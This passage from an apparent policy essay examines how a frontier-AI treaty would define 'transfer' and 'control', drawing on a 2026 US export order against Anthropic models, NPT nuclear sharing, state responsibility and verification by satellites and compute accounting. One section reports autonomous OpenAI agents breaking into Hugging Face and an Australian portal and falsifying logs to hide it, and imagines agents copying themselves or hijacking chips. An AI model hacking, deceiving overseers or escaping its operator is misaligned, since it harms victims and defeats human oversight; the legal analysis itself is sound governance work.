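Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the letter was still secret three days after the order and most accounts were secondhand, as Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. One single-source report said officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern, and argued that the order denied little to an attacker because other models on sale could do the same things. Hoefer thinks there is also a serious case for the order, because a government cannot take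 back an ability once it has spread and may not want to wait for proof.

In another letter on 26 June, Mr Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" on a list, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. He did not mention Fable 5, so the version with more safeguards stayed blocked for longer. This makes some sense if the government cared most about knowing who the users were, since Fable 5 was open to the public. On 30 June the administration lifted the restrictions on both models after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

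### Is access an export?

Anthropic's foreign customers had never received the model's weights, only its answers to their questions. In issuing its order, the Commerce Department therefore assumed that access to a model can itself be an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had rejected that view for similar services in three advisory opinions.

The January 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with companies that rent out computing power. BIS said that such a company "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). DeButts (2014) adds that the provider was also not the exporter of anything the customer chose to send abroad. But BIS warned in the opinion that separate restrictions would apply to a provider that knew its service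 would directly assist certain prohibited activities.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its next opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", in January 2011 (BIS, *Advisory Opinions*). It concerned foreign technicians working for a cloud company, and Burns (2013) sums up the answer as "No Problem".

The 2014 opinion is closest to the Anthropic case. A company had asked about software that customers use on its servers without downloading it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) kept to its earlier position. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* illustrates this kind of use with a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server and can do everything a buyer of the program could do. Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014) says the opinion confirms that purely cloud-based services generally fall outside the rules, but warns that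 some common practices could still bring a provider within them.

On this reasoning, a customer who sends questions to Fable 5 from Canada does not receive an export of the model. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that all three opinions were still on the BIS website. The letter relied on two powers, one to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and one to block exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously been used to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. The lawyers also note that the regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

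The text of the export rules as they stood seems to support the advisory opinions rather than the letter. The department's best defence is that a model's answers, unlike an edited photograph, might deserve control in their own right, for example if Mythos writes working code to break into a bank. Mayer Brown mentions a narrower interpretation along these lines, in which the government was targeting the models' offensive output. But this would justify controlling only particular answers, and the letter applied equally to a Canadian who used Fable 5 to summarise contracts.

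A lawsuit that might have settled whether access is an export ended without a ruling on that question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported, and had signalled that it would also seek an injunction. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on the model. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, describes the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

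### Congress and the November rule

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as a separate category, alongside exports and transfers. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill. WilmerHale reported in mid-November that the bill had not become law. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill counts against the June letter, since Congress would hardly need to grant BIS a power it already had.

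The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without the bill, issuing a rule in November on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop such companies from getting around existing limits on chip exports. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100 chips would exceed the limit. The rule would not cover the same chips in Virginia, because they have never left the United States.

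The November rule's definition of "transfer" would worry anyone drafting a treaty. BIS considers it a transfer when a data centre abroad switches its chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one, even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner.

BIS also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, suppliers had needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. Many companies thought this allowed them to put chips in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers. BIS now says the phrase always covered some of these arrangements, including any in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's article mocks the idea that the ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing. The wording gives BIS some support, since "for" can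 mean "for the benefit of", but an exporter who read the rule in 2023 had little warning of this interpretation.

### What a treaty would have to define

A treaty could avoid much of the difficulty of defining a transfer by banning the release of weights and regulating access separately. A transfer would occur when a party gave anyone else a readable copy of a model's weights or the key to an encrypted copy, or failed to stop a company from doing so. This definition would cover publication but not API sales or encrypted storage. The parties would still have to decide whether a government agency may give a copy to another agency or to a contractor, because "anyone", read literally, includes both.

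The definition should cover altered copies too. A company could compress a forbidden model, or change a small share of its weights with further training, and claim that the published version was a different model. Drafters could address this by applying Article 2 to every model that starts from the weights of a forbidden one. Distillation, which trains a separate model on the forbidden model's answers, would need its own clause, perhaps one requiring providers to stop customers from collecting answers on a large scale. Enforcement would be imperfect, since a customer can spread the questions over many accounts.

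"Transfer" also implies that the owner hands the model over willingly. If spies steal a model, its owner has not transferred it on either reading, even though the thief now has a complete copy. The sample treaty does not require parties to protect their weights, so a government could leave a server badly guarded, let an ally take the file and report a theft. A duty to secure the weights would weaken that excuse.

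If a treaty banned access for certain countries, providers would need time to build identity checks before it took effect. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June, so a restriction on foreigners shut out Americans as well. Providers would also need to know who uses the products that other companies build on their models. Reddie observes that this approach makes private companies the gatekeepers of an important technology, though their commercial interests may not match the public's.

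If the parties left "transfer" undefined, each would probably choose the meaning that suited its own industry. The leading American companies mostly sell access and keep their weights private, while several leading Chinese companies publish theirs. American lawyers would therefore say that publishing a model transfers it and selling access does not. Chinese lawyers could argue that publishing a model isn't a transfer because there is no recipient, and that a foreign ministry that subscribes to an American model has in effect received it.

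Each side could find support in American practice. China could cite the June 2026 letter to argue that access is an export, and the January 2025 rule to argue that published weights need no control. The United States could cite its three advisory opinions. None of these would bind the other parties, because the Vienna Convention gives a term a special meaning only if the parties intended it. Later practice can help interpret a treaty if it shows that the parties agree, but here it would show that they disagree.

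Inspectors would not resolve this disagreement. Companies publish weights and sell subscriptions openly, so both governments would know the facts within hours and disagree only about the law. If a Chinese company published a model above the threshold and the United States suspended the treaty for material breach, the two governments might later agree on what "transfer" should have meant, but people all over the world would still have the model.

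## Who controls an AI model?

Article 2 of the sample treaty also forbids a party to transfer control over a model, so agreeing on what "transfer" means would settle only part of the article. "Control" has at least four meanings in the relevant law.

| Meaning of control | Question | Where the law uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Who holds the object? | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Decision | Who can order or block its use? | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
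| Authority | Who has power over the people who hold it? | Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV |
| Direction | Who directed a particular act? | General law of state responsibility |

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the source of Article 2's wording, doesn't define control. Its parties have disagreed for decades about whether a state can station nuclear weapons in another country and still control them.

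### Custody and decision in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States has shared nuclear weapons with its NATO allies since 1954. It now keeps some in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In peacetime the weapons stay in American custody while allied crews train to use them, and in a war the United States could release them to those crews. All NATO members except France help make nuclear policy in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group.

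Article I of the treaty bans nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or "control over such weapons", and Article II bans the other parties from receiving either. The allies have no control in peacetime if the word means custody, but they may already have some if it includes influence over how the weapons would be used.

The negotiators knew about this problem. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025) describes three camps in the 1965 and 1966 talks. NATO members wanted to ban only an independent ability to fire nuclear weapons. Such a ban would have allowed a proposed "multilateral force" under joint allied control. The Soviet Union opposed joint control and any access for allied soldiers, but its proposals would not have stopped a nuclear power from stationing weapons abroad under its own command. India, Mexico, Poland and others wanted to ban stationing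 too.

The talks were stuck by April 1966, and the United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the two articles between themselves. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear…* (Alberque, 2017) reports that the Soviet side dropped wording that would have banned "participation in" nuclear arrangements, "access" to the weapons, training information and "emplacement" on allied territory. The Americans gave up the multilateral force. The final text relied on the terms "transfer" and "control", which each government could interpret in its own way.

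On 28 April 1967 the American negotiator, William Foster, gave his Soviet counterpart a list of four questions from US allies, with the American answers. According to these, the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, so allies could own missiles and aircraft without warheads and plan nuclear defence together. They could also host American weapons, because stationing involved no transfer of the weapons or of control over them unless a decision was made to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling".

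The Soviet negotiator took the paper without comment, as American officials had hoped. Their stated aim was "Soviet silence, or non-contradiction". *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (1967), a US briefing paper from that March, said that the Soviets understood the American interpretation but would not endorse it in public. Soviet diplomats and newspapers had objected, however, according to Hughes (1967) in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty*, a State Department intelligence note. Their main complaint was that West Germany might get a share in a future European nuclear force, not that American bombs were already in Europe.

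Silence can count as consent in international law if the circumstances call for an objection. Hood thinks the argument that Soviet silence was consent is possible but uncertain, partly because American officials doubted it themselves. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach wrote in April 1968 that the Soviet Union "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations". *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, finds only a tacit understanding that publicly challenging the American view would have hindered the deal.

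Even a firm agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union could not have settled the treaty's meaning for other countries. The United States published its interpretation on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, and by then 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing the American position.

The claim about wartime is the weakest part of that position. Alberque reports that both sides agreed in September 1966 that the treaty would not deal with control during a general war, but the text contains no such exception. Its supreme-interests clause suggests that a party at war stays bound unless it withdraws. In 1985 the parties also agreed on the aim of preventing proliferation "under any circumstances". Hood concludes that handing control to an ally would be a breach even in wartime. She finds no answer on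 stationing, training and joint planning in either the text or the parties' later conduct.

### From NATO to Belarus

At the treaty's first review conference, in 1975, the parties declared that everyone had faithfully observed Articles I and II, although American and Soviet weapons were openly stationed on allied territory. Objections later became more explicit. In 1985 Sri Lanka said that stationing was itself a forbidden transfer, and in 1995 the Philippines asked whether the Netherlands was a nuclear-weapon state. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called for an end to nuclear sharing in 2005 and called the practice a clear violation in 2022.

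China said in 2022 that nuclear sharing "is itself nuclear proliferation", but did not allege a breach of Articles I and II. Its Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls on nuclear-weapon states to end the practice and bring home all weapons deployed abroad. In *Outcome Pending Negotiations* (2026), written with NATO support, Mattelaer, Vansina and Verstraete reply that the historical record contradicts such criticism.

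Russia has argued both sides. In 2015 it called NATO's arrangements "a blatant violation", but in 2023 it announced it was stationing its own nuclear weapons in Belarus. President Vladimir Putin said Russia was doing what the Americans had done for decades, "without violating our obligations".

During a joint exercise in May 2026, a Russian convoy met a Belarusian missile unit in the field and gave it a warhead, probably a dummy, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026). The Russian directorate that looks after nuclear weapons says it keeps custody of the warheads until it receives an order to release them in a crisis.

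It is less clear who would decide to use the weapons. Mr Putin has said that Moscow will keep control but would let Belarus choose the targets in a conflict, Newsday reports. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, says the weapons are under his personal control, according to Belarus in Focus' *Putin reminded of the nuclear umbrella over Belarus*. Under the American interpretation of 1967, Russia has transferred nothing so far. But "control" ordinarily can also mean directing influence, and choosing a target is a good example.

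Ambiguity about nuclear sharing probably did make the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) describes the compromise on this issue as essential to the treaty's conclusion. The United States would not give up its existing sharing arrangements, and the Soviet Union would not endorse them in writing. The vague wording still gave the Soviet Union what it wanted most, a ban on West German ownership of nuclear weapons.

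The ambiguity also weakened the treaty, though not fatally. Other governments signed without knowing how the United States interpreted it, and NATO's example later gave Russia an excuse for its own nuclear sharing with Belarus. Nuclear sharing was again in dispute at the 2026 review conference, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. However, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that a disagreement over Iran was a major reason for the failure.

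An AI treaty would have less room to leave "control" undefined. In the 1960s the Soviet Union knew roughly what NATO's nuclear arrangements were, so it could judge what it was tolerating. Governments that left the term undefined in an AI treaty would be tolerating arrangements that do not exist yet and that they might never see.

### Weights in an ally's data centre

Suppose an American company trained a model above the threshold before the sample treaty took effect. It now stores the encrypted weights in a Dutch data centre, and the US government holds the decryption keys. The Dutch have custody of the disks, but the Americans decide whether anyone can run the model. In NATO's nuclear arrangements, the United States has both custody and the power to decide, so the American argument of 1967 fits this case only if control means the power to decide.

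Even that power becomes less clear once the model is running. If the United States unlocks the model for the Dutch defence ministry, it can cut off the service, but the ministry chooses what to ask. A Dutch officer who asks the model to find weaknesses in an enemy's power grid decides how to use it, much as Belarus would by choosing a target. To keep that decision, the United States would have to approve individual tasks, and there would probably be so many requests that it would have to leave most approvals to software.

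Nuclear weapons have locks for a similar purpose. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Members of Congress had earlier found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs under very light guard. A crew without the code cannot arm the weapon, and later versions disable it after several wrong attempts. The United States can therefore keep a bomb on an ally's territory and still decide whether anyone uses it.

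An encryption key protects a model less well than a lock protects a bomb, because the key controls only encrypted copies. Anyone who reads the weights while the model is running can save an unencrypted copy, which will still work if the key is changed. While a thief who defeated a bomb's lock would have one bomb that could explode once, a thief with readable weights could run the model indefinitely and give copies to others.

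The theft of a model would also be harder to notice than the theft of a bomb, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. A thief could even copy the encrypted file first and wait years for someone to leak the key.

A treaty could avoid some of this trouble by listing the powers a party must keep. It might allow storage abroad only if the owner's government alone could unlock the model, the host could not read the weights, and no other government could choose the model's tasks. The last condition would rule out most shared military use. Parties that want to allow it should say so openly, instead of relying on a private interpretation as the Americans did in 1967.

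### Control through authority over companies

The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a government can also control a model without holding the weights or the keys. An Australian commentary, The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), concludes that access to critical systems depends on "sovereign authority", not on markets or partnerships.

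Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of biological weapons within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". Jurisdiction is the legal power to make and enforce rules. A state normally has it over everyone on its territory and, to a more limited extent, over its citizens and companies abroad. Control covers places where a state has power in practice, such as land its army occupies. A government therefore can't escape the convention by moving a weapons laboratory to occupied territory.

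The duty to prohibit requires a law. The duty to prevent also requires some effort to enforce it, but probably doesn't make the government answerable for every private crime. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, although Japan had a law against biological weapons. The strain was harmless and nobody is known to have died. No government appears to have accused Japan of violating the convention.

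Under a similar article for frontier AI, a government would need its own inspectors and technical staff and the power to stop a training run, as well as a statute that sets a numerical limit. Its rules would also have to cover cloud companies, whose customers may do the training. A state that banned the training but had nobody to enforce the ban would do little to prevent it.

Training abroad would often involve two governments. If an American company trained a forbidden model in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates would have jurisdiction over the data centre and the United States over the company. Both would have a duty to act, so one could still enforce the ban if the other were lax.

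The company could complicate this by training the model through an Emirati subsidiary, which is legally a foreign company. Article 1 of the sample treaty covers only people and companies "under its jurisdiction", so the United States could claim that it was not responsible for the subsidiary. Adding the words "or control" might not be enough, because the parent company, not the US government, controls the subsidiary. The treaty would be safer if it mentioned subsidiaries explicitly.

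### When a company's act counts as the state's

A government is not legally responsible for a company's acts merely because it has authority over the company. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a much stricter test in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force, and had helped select targets. The court held that this did not make the United States legally responsible for the contras' abuses, which would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including arming the rebels and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

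The court applied the same test in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's case against Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica. A UN criminal tribunal had used a looser test of "overall control", but the ICJ declined to use it to decide whether a state was responsible. It found that Serbia had not directed the massacre and did not have effective control over it. But it found that Serbia had violated a separate duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the killers and did not use that influence.

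Under this test, a government could buy a company's models, subsidise its data centres and lend it experts without becoming responsible for a forbidden training run by that company. The other parties would have to show that the government had ordered or directed the run. Evidence of this would be hard to get even with inspectors.

A duty to prevent is easier to apply, because a violation is the government's own failure. Schmid and Erceiş (2023) make this argument about cyber operations in *The Attribution of Omissions*, finding that attributing an omission to a state is far more straightforward than governments seem to realise. The sample treaty contains a duty to prevent for training but not for transfers.

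### Human control over what a system does

In discussions of military AI, "control" often also means a person's ability to supervise and stop a machine. The understanding between Mr Trump and Mr Xi about military decisions concerns this kind of control, which has little to do with who owns the weights. A government may hold the only copy of a model and all its keys yet be unable to predict what the model will do, while another may rent access to a foreign model and have an official check every answer before anyone acts on it.

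A treaty meant to ensure human control would therefore need a separate rule, which could specify which decisions need a person's approval, what that person must know and how much time they must have to refuse. Article 2's ban on transferring "control" would not require any of this.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy AI agents (models that can carry out tasks on their own) designed to follow instructions unless an action would violate a chosen treaty. Compliance could then depend less on each official's good faith. But the operator would have to leave the restriction in place, and the agents would have to recognise violations reliably. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that technical, legal and political hurdles remain.

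### When a model acts against its operator's wishes

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. OpenAI soon acknowledged that its models were responsible. According to *How the OpenAI Hugging Face hack may affect the geopolitics of AI* (Hendrix, 2026), OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities internally and had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the agents acted in unanticipated ways. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that there were nearly 700 agents and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

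The Australian incident raises the treaty question more directly, because the victim was another state. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the US government directed OpenAI's agents. Under the effective-control test, the intrusion was therefore not an act of the United States, whether or not OpenAI wanted it to happen.

The United States could still be responsible for failing to prevent the intrusion. According to an article in Just Security, states arguably have a duty of care when they allow companies to develop AI agents on their territory, and this duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse. Such a duty would depend on what the government knew and what it could reasonably have done. An isolated accident would be easier to excuse than a second one with the same cause.

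The answer would be different if a government agency had run the test. *Australia's OEWG non-paper*, from the Australian foreign ministry, relies on the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility to attribute cyber operations. Under those articles, a state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The articles were written for people, but it would be strange if a government were less responsible for a machine it cannot control than for a soldier who disobeys orders. *Treaty-Following AI* would also attribute an agent's acts to the state that deployed it, though it leaves agents deployed by private companies for later work.

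A government might plead force majeure, a defence for a state that cannot comply because of an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control. The defence fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk. A state whose military laboratory weakened a model's safeguards and then tested the model's hacking skills would struggle to show that it had neither caused the situation nor accepted the risk.

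International law has no general rule that a breach must be deliberate, so the wording of each treaty decides how much fault is necessary. Domestic law has a similar difficulty. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be hard to apply if the problem was careless design or containment rather than a deliberate intrusion.

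The Hugging Face intrusion would not have violated the sample treaty, which doesn't cover hacking. But if an agent copied a forbidden model to a foreign server against its operator's wishes, the operator's government could say that nobody had transferred it. If an agent instead hijacked enough chips to start a forbidden training run, the government could say that it had not "allowed" the training, unless it knew about the run or should have known. In both cases the other parties would face the danger that the treaty was meant to prevent, but would have no clear breach to complain about.

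The drafters could require each party to prevent a model from copying itself, stop an escaped model and warn the other parties immediately. They could also make states liable for damage without proof of fault. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects does this for accidents on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half what Canada had claimed. GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* describes cross-border AI liability as fragmented and largely untested, and warns that a small state may have nobody it can readily compel to pay.

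## What can states see without an inspection body?

The sample treaty gives nobody a right to inspect, but its parties could still watch one another. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their first limits on nuclear missiles with their own satellites, radar and listening posts, known as national technical means. These worked for missiles because the treaties limited things that could be counted in photographs.

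### Counting missiles from above

American spy satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos, which took many months to build, so that year's interim agreement on strategic arms limited launchers and not the missiles themselves. In that agreement and the treaty on missile defences, both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other "national technical means" of verification, and not to deliberately hide things from them. Officials from both sides met regularly in a joint commission to discuss anything suspicious, but the commission had no inspectors.

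*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties. All ten promises of non-interference and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties.

A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile carries. The negotiators of the 1979 SALT II treaty therefore agreed that once a type of missile had flown with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying several. They also restricted the encryption of radio signals from test flights, since each side used those signals to study the other's missiles.

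Satellites couldn't detect missiles stored indoors or show what was inside a covered truck. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned stored missiles too, so verifying it required inspectors on site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what came out of its gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

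The best-known success of national technical means came in 1983, when American satellites found a radar that had been under construction for several years near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was deep inland. Moscow called it a space-tracking station and didn't admit the violation until 1989. The satellites gave the United States years of warning but couldn't settle the dispute over the radar's purpose.

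The sample treaty's three articles do not forbid concealment. A party could put a data centre underground or disguise it as a factory, and it would breach the treaty only if it trained a forbidden model there.

### What one state can see of another's AI

Most signs of AI work that are visible from outside concern training, and hardly any concern copies of a model's weights.

| Sign | Training | Deployment | Copies of weights | When it appears |
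|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Room for a large run | Room to serve many users | Nothing | A year or more before use |
| Power and cooling | The chips are busy | The chips are busy | Nothing | As soon as the site runs |
| Chip purchases | The most an owner could train | The most an owner could run | Nothing | Months before use |
| Published models | Clues to the size of a past run | Public services only | Open publication | After training |
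| Staff movements | A possible new project | Very little | Very little | Weeks to years after the move |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Possibly everything | Possibly everything | Possibly everything | Unpredictable |

Construction gives the earliest warning. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment most distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. The hundred-day run on 29,000 chips would need 30 to 45 megawatts, so a single new site of that size would be hard to hide. But 10,000 chips could do the same calculation in 290 days.

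Analysts can also see a building without knowing what it is for. Syria began building a nuclear reactor around 2001 and disguised its shape. American analysts found the building in satellite pictures but couldn't establish its purpose until 2007, when they received photographs of the inside.

A government could try to hide its chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied a 100,000-chip cluster on the seabed. They think heat sensors would probably miss it outside shallow, calm water. But the builders would need large steel pressure vessels and one of the 20 to 30 ships that can lay suitable power cables. Other states can track those ships.

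Repairs would be an even bigger problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the 29,000-chip run would have about 14 interruptions a day, and nobody could open a sealed capsule to replace a faulty connection. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely put the site underground or disguise it as a factory.

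Once a data centre is running, its heat and electricity use show that the chips are busy but not what they are doing. Training does produce a pattern in power use because thousands of chips pause and restart together, and Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts. An operator can hide these swings with batteries or by running meaningless calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes power use as a poor way to identify a chip's task if a well-equipped state is trying to cheat.

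Chip sales give other governments an idea of how much AI training a country could do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but that Epoch's survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies that Epoch couldn't identify. If those chips worked together perfectly, they could complete the forbidden run in under three days. Smuggling makes any count of China's chips less reliable, and even an accurate count would show only that China could break the treaty, not whether it had.

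A published model gives evidence about a run that has already finished. Researchers often estimate training compute in FLOP as

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each small piece of text, called a token, and D is the number of tokens in training. Anyone can count the weights in an open-weight model. If N is 200 billion and the developer reports 60 trillion tokens, the run took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP and was legal under the sample treaty. If the true number was 90 trillion, the run took 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP and was a violation. The file doesn't record which figure is right.

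Public services reveal even less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that these services don't show what a government or company runs in private, and that a dishonest provider might recognise a test and change the answers. A foreign service that resembles an American model might be running stolen weights, or it might have learned from the American model's answers. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying models through their answers. China called the accusation "groundless". American companies at least have records of the questions their models receive, but a government that copies a model file to an ally creates no record in a third country.

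Changes in where scientists work or what they publish can reveal a project before it produces anything. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence in AI, because companies already keep much of their research secret. Baker and colleagues note that AI may also replace some of the engineers whose movements or whistleblowing would have exposed a project.

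Spies and whistleblowers are the only sources in the table that could reveal every kind of violation. But in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies can reliably track all the computation in a rival's data centres. Human sources can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ-weapons laboratories.

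### What cooperation would add

With the other side's cooperation, a state could check what the chips are doing as well as count buildings. Harack and colleagues published a study of this in 2025 for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues), considers what the United States and China might accept. The table compares these two studies with the reports by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

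| Report | Assumptions | Main finding | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Training can spread over many small sites, methods improve quickly, and a treaty may cover secret military uses | States could verify rules for data centres, but hardly for AI weapons | Not today, but feasible after about five years of serious work |
| Scher and Thiergart | Governments strongly want a deal, and a well-equipped state may try to cheat | Verification is probably feasible, even at short notice, with enough access | Inspections could start immediately, but most methods need years of research |
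| Baker and colleagues | The rules cover work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months | Six largely independent layers could each reveal violations | Methods that rely on people are nearly ready, while a state could evade the technical ones |
| Shih and colleagues | China and the United States share some AI risks and may need stronger measures later | Oversight, technical proof and infrastructure could complement one another | Maturity varies, and the methods need more research and testing |

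The reports are more optimistic about technology than about politics, and none predicts that the United States and China will agree to verification. They are also not fully independent of one another, since Scher and Miles Brundage both contributed to the Oxford report and Brundage also worked with Baker.

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. National intelligence doesn't need the consent of the state being monitored. Whistleblower programmes would work much better with that consent, because foreign officials could then meet employees regularly and in person.

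Sensors would support what researchers call compute accounting. The owner of a data centre declares every large job, and the other side checks whether those jobs account for all the work the chips have done. The accounts have to be quite precise. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and the forbidden run needs 2.9 million, so an error of 8 per cent could hide it.

Inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs were real. In the Oxford scheme, devices in the data centre would make a short digital fingerprint of the code and data in each job. The owner would later take those files to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and secured, where a matching fingerprint would prove they were the right ones. An agreed program would then examine the files and report only whether the job broke the rules. Harack and colleagues think simple devices outside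 the chips might be ready after several months of focused work, while redesigned chips would take years to make up a useful share of the world's stock.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but a link to the outside that is fast enough only to send text to customers, and too slow for the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code. This would suit the sample treaty's limit on training.

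These methods cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret buildings. New chips are fairly easy to follow because a few companies dominate the supply chain, but the millions already sold would be much harder to find.

### Who would do the checking

Two governments could do most of this verification without a standing body. They already have satellites and spies, and they could exchange chip records, inspect each other's sites and build the neutral data centre together. In Andersson Sundén and colleagues' data, treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time.

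If all twenty parties to the sample treaty inspected one another, they would need 190 separate inspection arrangements. Few of them have good spy satellites, and a small state might not trust an American accusation against China. A standing body would be most useful for keeping a worldwide register of chips, running cameras and sensors all year in many countries, and producing findings that other governments would believe. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could instead rely on the United States and China to watch each other, but this would fail if the two had a common interest in ignoring a violation.

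### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

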